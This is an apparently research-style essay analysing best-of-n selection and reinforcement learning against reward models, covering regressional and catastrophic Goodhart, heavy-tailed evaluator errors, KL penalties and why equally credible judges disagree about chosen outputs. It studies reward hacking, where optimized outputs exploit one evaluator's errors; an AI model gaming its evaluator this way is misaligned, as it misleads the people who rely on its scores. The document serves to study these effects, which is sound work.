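In the normal model, the absolute difference between two evaluators' scores is typically 0.50 for an ordinary candidate. When X's scores are used to pick the best of a hundred candidates, the typical difference for the selected candidate is still 0.50 between Y and Z, but 0.64 between X and Y. X's score is the highest of the three for about two thirds of selected candidates, compared with one third of ordinary candidates. With ten held-out evaluators instead of two, their scores for selected candidates would scatter around 2.0, while X's would average 2.5. An observer who saw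 all eleven sets of scores for enough prompts could work out which evaluator was used for selection.

This depends on the held-out evaluators being equally correlated with X. If Z had a correlation of 0.95 with X, perhaps because the same company trained both on similar data, then the option X scores highest would average 2.38 from Z and 2.01 from Y. The two held-out evaluators would disagree more than usual, and Z's score would be close to X's.

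### One output compared with a hundred

The gap is an average, and individual outputs vary widely around it. For the best of a hundred candidates at ρ = 0.8, the gap averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Nearly all of this variation comes from Y's score, which is uncertain even when X's is known. In about one case in five, Y scores the chosen output higher than X does. An output picked at random also has about a one in five chance of a gap of 0.50 or more.

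Suppose an observer sees a single answer that one judge scores 0.50 higher than another does, and wonders whether the developer selected it using the first judge. In this model, such a gap is only about 1.4 times as likely if the developer took the answer that judge scored highest out of a hundred as if they took one at random, so it is hardly any evidence of selection. The observer would learn more from the first judge's score itself.

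The same gap is easier to detect when averaged over many prompts. With ten independent prompts, the standard error of the average gap is 0.19, so a gap of 0.50 is 2.6 standard errors from zero. With a hundred, the standard error falls to 0.06, and the gap is about eight standard errors from zero. Evaluation sets for language models usually contain at least hundreds of prompts, so a gap of this size would be easy to detect.

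It would also be easy to misread, because a difference in leniency survives averaging. If X scores everything 0.50 higher than Y does, the average gap over a hundred prompts will be 0.50 even without selection. Putting the two evaluators on a common scale removes an overall difference, but Afrin and Shihab point out that it doesn't necessarily remove differences tied to particular prompts. For example, one judge may be stricter than another about poetry but more lenient about code. If both evaluators also score the rejected candidates, the average gap across all the candidates for a prompt measures leniency, and the winner's gap minus that average measures the effect of selection.

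### Regressional Goodhart

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways a target can go wrong into four kinds, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines more formally.

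Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall that arises because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the measure equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. An option with a very high measure probably has both a high goal value and a lot of favourable noise, so its goal value is predictably lower than its measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that reason about a world they are part of, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is unlikely to be the best.

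The other three kinds involve more than noise. In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches unusual options for which the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as when wind is too fast for an instrument to record accurately. In causal Goodhart, somebody changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher improves a class's results by altering the grades. In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own goals exploit the measure, as when a reward for dead cobras in colonial India supposedly led people to breed the snakes.

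None of these three appears in the derivation above. It assumes that the correlation is the same for extreme candidates as for ordinary ones, that the candidates exist before anyone scores them, and that nobody writes them to raise X's scores. Best-of-n with a moderate n can come close to meeting these assumptions. Reinforcement learning departs from them further, because the evaluator's scores change what the model writes next.

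The derivation does contain regressional Goodhart, with a second evaluator in place of the goal. For a measure that equals a goal plus independent normal noise averaging zero, Gao and colleagues predict the goal with the same shrinkage formula that decision analysts use, in which the weight w is the goal's share of the measure's variance. Here the shared component replaces the goal, and X's idiosyncratic component replaces the noise. On the standardized scale the average is zero and w equals ρ, because the correlation between two equally reliable evaluators is exactly the proportion of variance they share. The expected shared component of X's favourite is therefore ρm. Y's score for it is also ρm on average, because Y's own idiosyncratic component averages zero.

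On average, then, Y's score shows the same shortfall as the goal would, unless the evaluators share errors. In any single case, Y's score is a noisier measure of it. At ρ = 0.8, the shared component has a standard deviation of 0.4 around its expected value, and Y's score has a standard deviation of 0.6.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, which includes this case, doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that a definition that includes it must be very broad. The objection has some force, because Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses, and here the rule that Y averages ρx holds at every score. Yet a researcher who looked only at the winners would see something like a collapse. If X picks the best of a hundred answers to each of many prompts, the correlation between X's and Y's scores is only about 0.5 among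 the winning answers, compared with 0.8 among all the answers. Neither evaluator has changed, but the winners all have similar, high scores from X, and this narrower range lowers the correlation.

Sources also appear to disagree about how serious the problem is. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four and unavoidable, whereas *Embedded Agency* considers it the easiest to beat, by using Bayesian reasoning. Both are right, because correcting a score is different from choosing a better output. Shrinking X's score from 2.51 to 2.01 gives an accurate forecast of Y's score. But when X is equally reliable for every candidate, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking, so X picks the same output and Y still loses 0.50 by its own scores. Only better information about the candidates, such as the other evaluators' scores, would reduce that loss.

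The regressional kind is mild. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model of goal plus discrepancy and finds that normally distributed discrepancies produce only a very weak form of the law. When discrepancies have much heavier tails than the goal, the paper derives the strong form, in which a higher measure goes with a lower goal value among the top-scoring options.

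Gao and colleagues used this difference to interpret their experiments. They treated a large reward model as the goal and optimized language models against smaller reward models trained to imitate it. If regressional Goodhart were the only effect, the large model's score would have to keep rising with the smaller model's, but it rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the large model's score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The smaller model's score rose roughly linearly with d, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the amount by which α falls short of the slope of that line measures the regressional effect. The β term, which eventually turns the curve downward, must come from another Goodhart effect or from noise that breaks the formula's assumptions.

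## Whether the chosen outputs are those on which evaluators disagree most

In the table of essay marks, each examiner chose the essay on which their own mark most exceeded the other two examiners' marks. Conclusion C, that the chosen outputs are those on which the evaluators disagree most, therefore holds exactly there, but it does not hold in general. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.8, the gap between evaluators on the chosen output is only about a third of the largest gap in the pool. Conclusion C is nearly true if the evaluators occasionally make enormous errors, but most measurements of reward models so far have not found such errors.

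### The largest gap in the pool

In the normal model, the difference between X's and Y's scores of a candidate has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)). With m again standing for the average highest of n normal scores, the largest of n such differences averages

largest gap = m√(2(1 − ρ))

The gap for X's favourite averages (1 − ρ)m. Dividing the second by the first gives

fraction of the largest gap = √((1 − ρ)/2)

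The correlation between X's score and the gap in X's favour is 0.32 when the two evaluators' scores have a correlation of 0.8, and 0.5 when they have a correlation of 0.5. In a pool of 100 candidates with an evaluator correlation of 0.8, the gap averages 0.50 for the chosen output and 1.59 for the candidate with the largest gap. Typically, about 28 of the other 99 candidates have a larger gap in X's favour than the chosen output.

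The candidate with the largest gap between X's and Y's scores is usually mediocre, so X does not choose it. On average, X gives it 0.79 and Y gives it −0.79. In this model, the difference between two evaluators' scores is independent of their average, so the most disputed candidate is no better than any other on the two scores combined. X's favourite gets 2.51 from X and 2.01 from Y, because most of its score comes from the component the evaluators share.

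The fraction doesn't depend on the number of candidates. A longer search widens the winner's gap, in line with conclusion B, but it widens the largest gap in the same proportion. Conclusion C also fails when the correlation is low. Even if X and Y were uncorrelated, the fraction would be only 0.71, because the largest gap requires both a high score from X and a low score from Y, and searching on X's scores doesn't help find the latter. The pool also contains candidates that Y rates far higher than X does, and although these are disagreements too, a search on X's scores tends to miss them.

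### Light and heavy tails

The result changes if the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, meaning that values far from the average are more common. Adult height has light tails. Very few people are even slightly taller than the tallest person in a city, and nobody is twice as tall. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values more than four standard deviations above the average are also more than five above it. Financial returns have heavy tails, and one day's loss can be far larger than any other in a decade. A tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In a power law with tail index a, that probability is proportional to 1/xᵃ. If a is 3, one in eight of the values above any high threshold is also above twice that threshold.

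The distinction matters because X's score is a sum of two components. When such a sum is very large, both components are usually fairly large if they are independent and normal, but usually only one is large if they are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the correlation is still 0.8 and the shared component is still normal, but the idiosyncratic components follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has power-law tails of index 3. In a pool of a hundred, about one candidate will have a shared component above 2.1, and about one will have an idiosyncratic component from X above 1.2. The shared component still has the most influence on which candidate wins. In a pool of ten thousand, these thresholds rise to 3.3 and 5.7, so the winner is usually a candidate with a very large idiosyncratic component from X. With normal idiosyncratic components, the second threshold would rise only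 from 1.0 to 1.7.

As the search continues, X's winning score comes almost entirely from X's idiosyncrasies, and Y's score of the winner falls back toward average. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the corresponding result for a score that equals true value plus an independent error. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value of outputs scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises.

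The fraction of the largest gap then approaches a limit that depends on the tail. A huge gap in X's favour can arise because X overrates a candidate enormously or because Y underrates one enormously. If the errors are symmetric, these are equally likely, so huge gaps are twice as common as huge scores from X. Under a power law with tail index a, doubling the number of draws multiplies the expected maximum by 2^(1/a). The fraction therefore tends to 2^(−1/a), which is about 0.79 when a = 3. In about half of very large pools, X's favourite is the candidate with the largest gap in X's favour. If the evaluators sometimes overrate outputs enormously but never underrate them to the same extent, the fraction tends to 1 and conclusion C is nearly true.

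The opposite happens if the shared component has the heavier tail. A very high score from X then almost always means that the output's shared component is extreme, so the other evaluators also score it very highly. Swapping the two components in the theorem shows that the winner's idiosyncratic component, and therefore the gap, averages close to zero after a long enough search. Conclusion B fails here because the average gap grows at first and later shrinks.

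| Shared component | Idiosyncratic components | Main source of the winning score in a very long search | Fraction of the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Both, in fixed proportion | √((1 − ρ)/2) |
| Normal | Power law, symmetric | Idiosyncratic component | 2^(−1/a) |
| Power law | Normal | Shared component | Falls toward 0 |

If both components have equally heavy tails, the chosen output is usually extreme in only one of them. Either every evaluator rates it extremely highly or only X does, and moderate gaps between X's rating and the others' are uncommon.

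A short search may not show which case applies. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) simulated best-of-n selection with up to 512 candidates, whose true values had a fixed maximum. With normal errors, the average true value of the winner kept rising. With errors from Student's t distribution with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, it rose and then fell at all six correlations tested. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, even though the theory implies it must eventually return to average. With errors from the Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially and so lie on the border between light and heavy, the winner's true value levels off between the average and the best possible.

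### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues examine whether the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning prevents the trained model from exploiting errors in the score. Their main theorem is that if the starting model's scores have a heavy tail, a trained model can exceed any target average score while keeping its KL divergence from the starting model as small as one likes.

For example, suppose the probability that the starting model's answer scores above t is 1/t³. Change the model so that one answer in a hundred scores above 1,000, and leave the other answers as they were. The average score rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.15, which is less than the bound for best-of-two. Now let one answer in 100,000 score above 1,000,000 instead. The average again rises by at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003. Very high scores are rare under the starting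 model, but not rare enough for either change to produce a large divergence. With a normally distributed score, raising the average by ten standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 50.

If the high scores come from errors and true value has a light tail, such a model is hardly more useful than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the model does not end up worse than before. A held-out evaluator with independent errors would give the model's outputs about the same average score as before training, while the optimized evaluator's average could be arbitrarily high. The gap would come from a tiny minority of outputs, so an evaluation on a few hundred prompts could easily miss it.

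The theorem guarantees that such models exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing. They also prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the average true value arbitrarily high.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that replacing the KL divergence penalty with a Rényi divergence penalty limits the average score for a family of heavy tails that are thinner than power laws. Compared with KL, Rényi divergence gives a larger penalty for making a rare output vastly more likely. In their experiments, the Rényi penalty also kept the optimized score closer to a separate "gold" score than the KL penalty did.

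### What the tails of reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (units of text). They also had Starling score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and estimated the tail index from the highest scores. The small model's scores of random text and Starling's scores of Llama's text were approximately normal. Starling's scores of random text were harder to classify because one outlier could have indicated a heavy tail.

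Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran an algorithm that searched for token sequences with the highest Starling score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search found nothing like the theorem's large gains at low KL divergence, although a stronger search might find higher scores.

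These measurements are of scores, so the distribution of errors has to be inferred. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score is strong evidence of light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error would have to be cancelled out by another heavy-tailed component of the score. By the same reasoning, a light-tailed score is strong evidence that an evaluator's idiosyncratic component is light-tailed.

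More recent measurements are mostly consistent with this. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, studied how Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, scored answers to competition mathematics problems. They sampled 5,000 completions of each of two partly written answers. A normal curve fitted the top 20% of the scores better than it fitted the whole distribution, and nine further examples looked similar. However, 5,000 samples would not reveal a tail that becomes heavy only beyond the top one in 5,000.

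The evidence from larger pools is less clear. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, had six reward models score 10,000 answers to each problem, covering 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They tested which distributions fitted the scores for one set of mathematics problems. For one reward model's scores of correct answers, the normal distribution passed in 47% of cases, a skewed normal, which is also light-tailed, in 74%, and a skewed t distribution, which allows heavy tails, in 81%. Allowing heavy tails improved the pass rate only slightly, but these tests can't rule them out.

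Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) analysed the scores that a toxicity classifier gave to completions by four language models, with 30,000 prompts each. The first estimates suggested very heavy tails, but this was an artefact of the scores being probabilities, which can't exceed 1. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, which have no limit, the tails were light. Kwa and colleagues' scores had no upper limit, so this artefact can't explain their result, and Zhou considers the two findings consistent.

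Zhou's correction also shows that how heavy a tail is depends on the scale. Converting probabilities to log-odds changes the gaps between candidates but never which one comes first. A judge that marks from 1 to 10 can't make an error of more than 9 points, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed in the sense used here. "Heavy" has a different meaning on such scales. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many candidates score close to the maximum. Its advice to select more cautiously in that case doesn't carry over to the tails discussed above.

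A direct test of conclusion C would have two evaluators score every candidate in a pool, then compare the gap between their scores for the winner with the largest gap in the pool. Yano and colleagues had six reward models score the same answers, so the necessary scores exist, but they analysed each model separately.

### When the size of the errors depends on quality

The fractions above depend on an evaluator's idiosyncratic component being independent of the shared one. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice and give a counterexample. Suppose true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs whose true value is within 1 of average, and zero for all others. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Yet very high scores come only from the middling outputs, because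 only those have errors, so the average true value of the top scorers returns to zero.

Something similar occurs in real reward models. Yano and colleagues found that correct answers usually had higher average scores than wrong ones, but that the scores of wrong answers usually varied more, with both true in about 71% of cases. When both are true and the scores in each group are normally distributed, the highest-scoring wrong answer must eventually overtake the highest-scoring correct one as candidates are added, however far apart the averages are. In practice this can take a very large number of candidates. With one of the Skywork reward models, overall accuracy rose from 33% with 32 candidates to 39% with 8,192, but on the problems where they found such a reversal, it fell from 16% to 5%.

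Two equally credible evaluators with this pattern can come closer to their maximum disagreement even without heavy tails. Suppose X's and Y's scores for wrong answers vary widely and are unrelated to each other. After a long enough search, the answer X scores highest is a wrong one that X overrates, and Y gives it the average score for a wrong answer. Their disagreement on that answer then approaches 0.71 of its maximum, the figure for uncorrelated evaluators, even if X and Y are strongly correlated over the whole pool.

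The result can be even worse when errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the true value. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) constructed a case in which the largest errors tend to occur on the outputs with the lowest true value. Selecting for a high score then drives the true value to its minimum, and a held-out evaluator with independent errors would score the selected output below average.

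Such reversals seem to be uncommon at the pool sizes that developers are likely to use. Gui and colleagues examined pools of 32 answers per prompt, covering five kinds of task and a range of reward models. Selecting from more candidates rarely made the chosen answers less accurate, and did so only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy when given both the question and the answer. When the researchers withheld the question, one model's accuracy on the harder problems peaked at four candidates and was six percentage points lower at 256. These results are weaker evidence about training, because answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning may differ from anything in such pools.

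### The prediction restated

Conclusion C should be replaced by a weaker claim. When a strong search selects outputs by the score of one of several equally credible evaluators, the evaluators will usually disagree more about the chosen outputs than about ordinary ones. On average, the optimized evaluator will score the chosen outputs higher than the held-out evaluators will. If the scores are roughly normal and the evaluators' correlation is between 0.5 and 0.8, this average gap will be between a third and a half of the largest gap in the pool.

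The gap will be close to the largest available only if the idiosyncratic components have heavy tails, the shared component has a lighter one, and the search is long enough to find rare, enormous errors. Even then, the gap will be somewhat smaller than the largest available if the evaluators are as prone to enormous underestimates as to enormous overestimates. If the shared component has the heavier tail, a long search will find outputs that all the evaluators score very highly, with gaps that are small compared with the scores.

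## Equal credibility when no true value is available

Premise 1 is that the evaluators are equally credible. This can mean that they did equally well on a test, that nobody has a reason to trust one over another, or that they have an equal right to be heard. Selecting by one evaluator's scores tends to produce a gap in all three cases, but what we can conclude from the gap depends on which case applies and on whether the outputs have a true value.

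### Accuracy, trust and standing

Two reward models have equal measured accuracy if, for example, each correctly predicts 71% of people's choices. Measuring accuracy requires reference answers. Researchers who test language-model judges usually collect several human ratings of each item and combine them into one "gold" label. If three of five raters call a joke offensive, a judge that agrees with them gets full credit and a judge that agrees with the other two gets none. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that a gold label may not exist when an item is ambiguous or when raters disagree on principle. It also finds that the usual tests can select judges that perform as much as 34% worse than those selected by other methods.

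Whether two evaluators have equal prior trust depends on what somebody knows about them. An exam board that hires two new examiners with similar experience can trust them equally without any test results, because it has no reason to prefer one. Equal test results don't guarantee equal trust. If two judges both score 80% on a benchmark, but the developers of one trained it on the benchmark's questions, its score is weaker evidence of accuracy. The proof of conclusion A relied on equal trust, because it required everyone's expectations to stay the same when the evaluators' names were swapped.

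Equal standing has little to do with reliability. A hospital might ask a doctor and a patient to score drafts of a leaflet, knowing that the doctor will look for missing warnings and the patient for sentences that are hard to follow. Swapping their names would change what the hospital expects, so the earlier proof doesn't apply. A similar one does. Suppose X's favourite is k and Y's favourite is l. Then X(k) is at least X(l), and Y(l) is at least Y(k). Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

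[X(k) − Y(k)] + [Y(l) − X(l)] ≥ 0

The first bracket is the gap if X chooses, and the second is the gap if Y chooses. Their sum is never negative, for any two evaluators and any pool of candidates. So if the hospital tosses a coin to decide whether the doctor or the patient chooses, the expected gap is zero or more, and it is zero only if each rates the other's choice as highly as their own. This version doesn't use premise 1, which is needed only to predict a gap in one particular direction when everyone knows that X is the optimized evaluator.

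The doctor and the patient may also use different scales, so an 8 from one may not mean the same as an 8 from the other. The sum above stays at zero or more if all the doctor's scores double, because the doctor still prefers the same draft, but the size of each gap changes. The hospital can avoid this problem by using only the patient's scores and measuring how far the doctor's choice falls below the patient's favourite. In the normal model, the average shortfall equals the average gap.

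### What equal accuracy leaves open

Two equally accurate evaluators can differ a great deal. If two reward models each correctly predict 80% of people's choices, they agree on every pair when they make the same mistakes, but on only 60% of pairs when their mistakes never overlap. If evaluators X and Y each have a correlation of r with a reference, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from 2r² − 1 to 1. For r = 0.9, the lower limit is 0.62. The gap between their scores for the best of a hundred candidates could then be anything from zero to 0.95 standard deviations, and testing each evaluator against the reference would not show how large it is.

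Testing the evaluators against each other helps, but a test on ordinary cases can miss disagreement about the best answers. Suppose two judges give the same scores to all answers except the top 1%, which they rank in opposite orders. A random sample of 500 answers contains about five from that 1%, too few to have much effect on the overall correlation. But the answer that either judge scores highest out of 500 will come from that 1% more than 99% of the time.

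Tests of judges have a related weakness, because they often mix easy comparisons with hard ones. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four answers from versions of the language model Llama, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The correlation between its scores and stored reference scores was 0.47 across all the answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that picking by the reference scores would have given. It found the answer with the best reference score 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

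The overall correlation was higher because it also reflected differences between prompts, which made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. These figures make it possible to split the overall correlation into two parts:

0.53 × √(0.74 × 0.81) + 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.41 + 0.06

Agreement about which prompts got good answers contributes 0.41 to the overall correlation, while agreement about which answer to a given prompt is better contributes only 0.06. The other figures imply a correlation of 0.53 between prompt averages. A judge without the second kind of agreement would be useless for choosing among answers to a prompt, but its overall correlation would still be 0.41.

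Easy cases can raise the overall correlation further. It rose to 0.82 when Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the four similar answers apart. When asked for scores, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of similar answers. In a separate test with two answers at a time, asking it to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. This advantage disappeared in a stricter test that used four answers and counted all the computation used.

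Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini had overall correlations of 0.59 and 0.56, close enough that many developers would treat them as equally credible. Among answers to the same prompt, GPT-4.1-mini had the higher correlation, 0.47 compared with 0.42. These correlations don't determine how often the two judges would choose the same answer.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Nine of the models were in the top twenty on the leaderboard of RewardBench, a standard test. Models based on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens, and those based on Gemma scored about 256,000. The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. The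 question has no correct answer, so the differences don't show that any of the models made a mistake. Christian and colleagues concluded that reward models with similar training are not interchangeable. Single tokens are unusual answers, though, and the differences may be smaller for the full-length answers that reward models normally score.

The best candidates in a large pool tend to be close in quality, and evaluators are less reliable at comparing such candidates. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared people's ratings of answers to open-ended questions with the scores of language models, reward models and judges. The correlations fell significantly when the comparison included only answers that people had rated about equally good. Part of this drop is automatic, since quality varies less among such answers. That part still matters, because a search for the best answer ends with a choice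 among answers of similar quality.

### Two calibrated evaluators

Even when a true value exists, a gap between the evaluators' scores doesn't show which evaluator is wrong. Suppose the candidates' quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and X and Y each receive a signal of it with independent noise of variance 0.25. The reliability of each signal is then 1/1.25, or 0.8. Suppose both evaluators apply the shrinkage that Smith and Winkler recommend, so each reports its signal multiplied by 0.8.

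X reports 2.0 when its signal is 2.5. The quality of such candidates averages 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0, so X is right on average. Y's signal for the same candidates also averages 2.0, because Y's noise averages zero. But Y also multiplies its signal by 0.8, so it reports 1.6 on average. The average gap is 0.4, even though X does not systematically overrate these candidates.

Now suppose both evaluators report their raw signals. For the same candidates, X reports 2.5, while true quality and Y's report both average 2.0. The two evaluators' reports differ again, but this time X has overrated its choice.

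| | X's report | Average quality | Y's average report | Gap | Overrating by X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk reports | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Raw signals | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With shrunk reports, Y underrates X's choices by 0.4, even though Y is as well calibrated as X. Quality averages 1.6 among all the candidates to which Y gives 1.6. But X's reports for those candidates average only 1.28, and the ones to which X gives 2.0 are better than the rest.

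Somebody who sees both shrunk reports should combine them with the formula

expected quality = 5/9 × (X's report + Y's report)

For reports of 2.0 from X and 1.6 from Y, this gives 2.0, the same as X's report alone. The simple average of 1.8 would be too low, because each evaluator has already shrunk its report to allow for its own noise, and two signals together are less noisy than one. Y's report of 1.6 is no evidence against X's choice, because it is the report to expect from Y if X's report of 2.0 is right on average. A report of 1.0 from Y would lower the estimate to 1.67, and 2.0 would raise it to 2.22.

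An evaluator that makes errors can't give scores that are both unbiased and properly shrunk, because unbiased scores vary more than quality does and properly shrunk scores vary less.

The two cases are identical on the standardized scale from the earlier sections, because dividing by each evaluator's standard deviation gives X a score of 2.24 and a gap of 0.45 in both. Shrinkage doesn't change the winner either. Landesberg saw this in practice after adjusting five judges' scores to fit the reference scores without changing their order. The adjustment raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but hardly changed the benefit of choosing by the judges' scores.

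### What scores alone cannot identify

A researcher who has only the scores can't tell which row of the table applies. Suppose X's and Y's scores each have a standard deviation of 0.89, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. They could be shrunk reports of a quality with a standard deviation of 1, in which case X is right about its favourites and Y underrates them. The same scores could also be raw signals of a quality with a standard deviation of 0.8, in which case Y is right on average and X overrates its favourites.

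Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this. They write each evaluator's score as the output's quality, plus a constant for that evaluator and prompt, plus an error. Now take any function h that averages zero over the candidates, add it to quality, and subtract it from every evaluator's error. The scores stay the same, because

(quality + h) + (error − h) = quality + error

Scores alone aren't enough to distinguish quality from an error that all the evaluators share. Suppose half the answers to a question are long and half are short. Length might have no value, with every evaluator overrating long answers by 1 point and underrating short ones by 1 point. Or length might really make long answers 1 point better and short ones 1 point worse, in which case the evaluators are right. The scores would be the same in both cases, however many evaluators there were.

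Subtracting one evaluator's score from another's cancels whatever the two scores share, including the true quality. If the scores are on a common scale, a researcher can therefore measure the gap between them without knowing the true quality, but can't measure how far either score is from it.

Doing that requires either outside evidence of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, or an assumption about how the errors behave. An exact check of a mathematical answer is a good anchor, but a stronger judge is a less certain one. If the anchor is noisy, subtracting it from every evaluator's score adds the same noise to all the estimated errors. That noise looks just like a mistake that all the evaluators share, and it leaves their disagreements with one another unchanged.

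Two anchors would solve this if their errors were unrelated to each other and to the evaluators' errors, because a researcher could then keep only the results that appear with both. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families for this purpose. The rank correlation between the judges was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The judges therefore tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders on the prompts that had no exact check and most needed an anchor. Landesberg's figures have the same limitation because, as Landesberg notes, the reference scores are themselves only proxies for quality. The correlation of 0.27 could therefore reflect errors in the reference as well as errors by GPT-5.

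### Error, taste and standpoint

The word "idiosyncratic" does not specify why X favours its choice. X may be mistaken about quality, have its own taste, or represent a legitimate concern that the other evaluators give less weight. In a simple model, the predicted gap is the same in all three cases, but it means something different in each.

If X is mistaken, the predicted gap between its score for its choice and another evaluator's score reflects the optimizer's curse. With raw scores and independent errors, the average gap equals the amount by which X overrates its choice. This interpretation fits best where somebody can check the answer, as in arithmetic, where a high score for a wrong sum is an error rather than a difference in taste.

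Under the taste reading, X's score accurately records how much X likes its choice. The listeners in Lavan and Sutherland's study who consistently found certain voices friendlier were not obviously wrong about anything. If X's taste is stable, its favourite is as good for X as the score indicates, so X has no reason to expect disappointment. The prediction is then about who benefits from the choice. With a hundred candidates and a correlation of 0.8, X's choice is worth 2.51 to X and 2.01 to Y on average, and Y's choice is worth the reverse. If they chose by the average of their scores instead, the winner would be worth 2.38 to each on average. This would be a compromise between two tastes and wouldn't correct an error.

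Marking the same outputs twice can separate a stable preference from a passing mood, but it can't show whether the stable preference is a matter of taste or an error. An examiner who favors essays with many quotations will probably do so the second time too. Deciding whether this is a mistake requires a view about whether quotations make an essay better.

The doctor and the patient both have legitimate standpoints. Each can give reasons for a score that the other ought to take seriously, and a good leaflet has to satisfy both. A gap between their scores therefore suggests that the chosen draft neglects something important. Such a gap can be worse than one in the normal model, where a longer search with X's scores also finds outputs that Y scores higher.

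Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which the value of a state of the world depends on several features, but a proxy measures only some of them. Resources are limited, so an increase in one feature eventually requires a decrease in another. Maximizing the proxy then drives every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible level. Neth compares the features to parties in a negotiation, and maximizing the proxy to choosing the best deal for only some of them.

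In Neth's example, the features are happiness, x, and beauty, y, and resources allow any combination in which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. There are initially 3 units of each. Evaluator X scores only happiness, and evaluator Y scores only beauty. Maximizing X's score raises happiness to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to 0. The gap between the two scores grows from 0 to about 4.25, mostly because Y's score falls. If true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, it drops from 6 to about 4.25.

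The normal model doesn't predict this, because it assumes that X and Y remain positively correlated however far the search goes. In Neth's example, the two conflict once the resources run out. But the theorem concerns only the end point of the search, and it doesn't guarantee that this is worse than the start. If the search started from 2 units of each, maximizing happiness would raise the total from 4 to 4.25.

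### Goodhart's law without true values

In a series of essays ending with *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner tries to describe the failures behind Goodhart's law without assuming that people have one set of "True Values". The essays are about AI systems that learn what people want by observing them. Steiner argues that even someone who knew the exact state of a person's brain could reasonably reach more than one conclusion about what that person wants.

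Steiner calls the usual picture "Absolute Goodhart" and proposes "Relative Goodhart" instead, in which we can compare inferred values only with other inferred values. On this view, the usual arguments show how optimizing strongly for one reasonable interpretation of a person's values produces outcomes that score badly on others. If each interpretation counts as an evaluator, this is close to the claim about equally credible evaluators, although Steiner has in mind something larger than the modest gap in the normal model.

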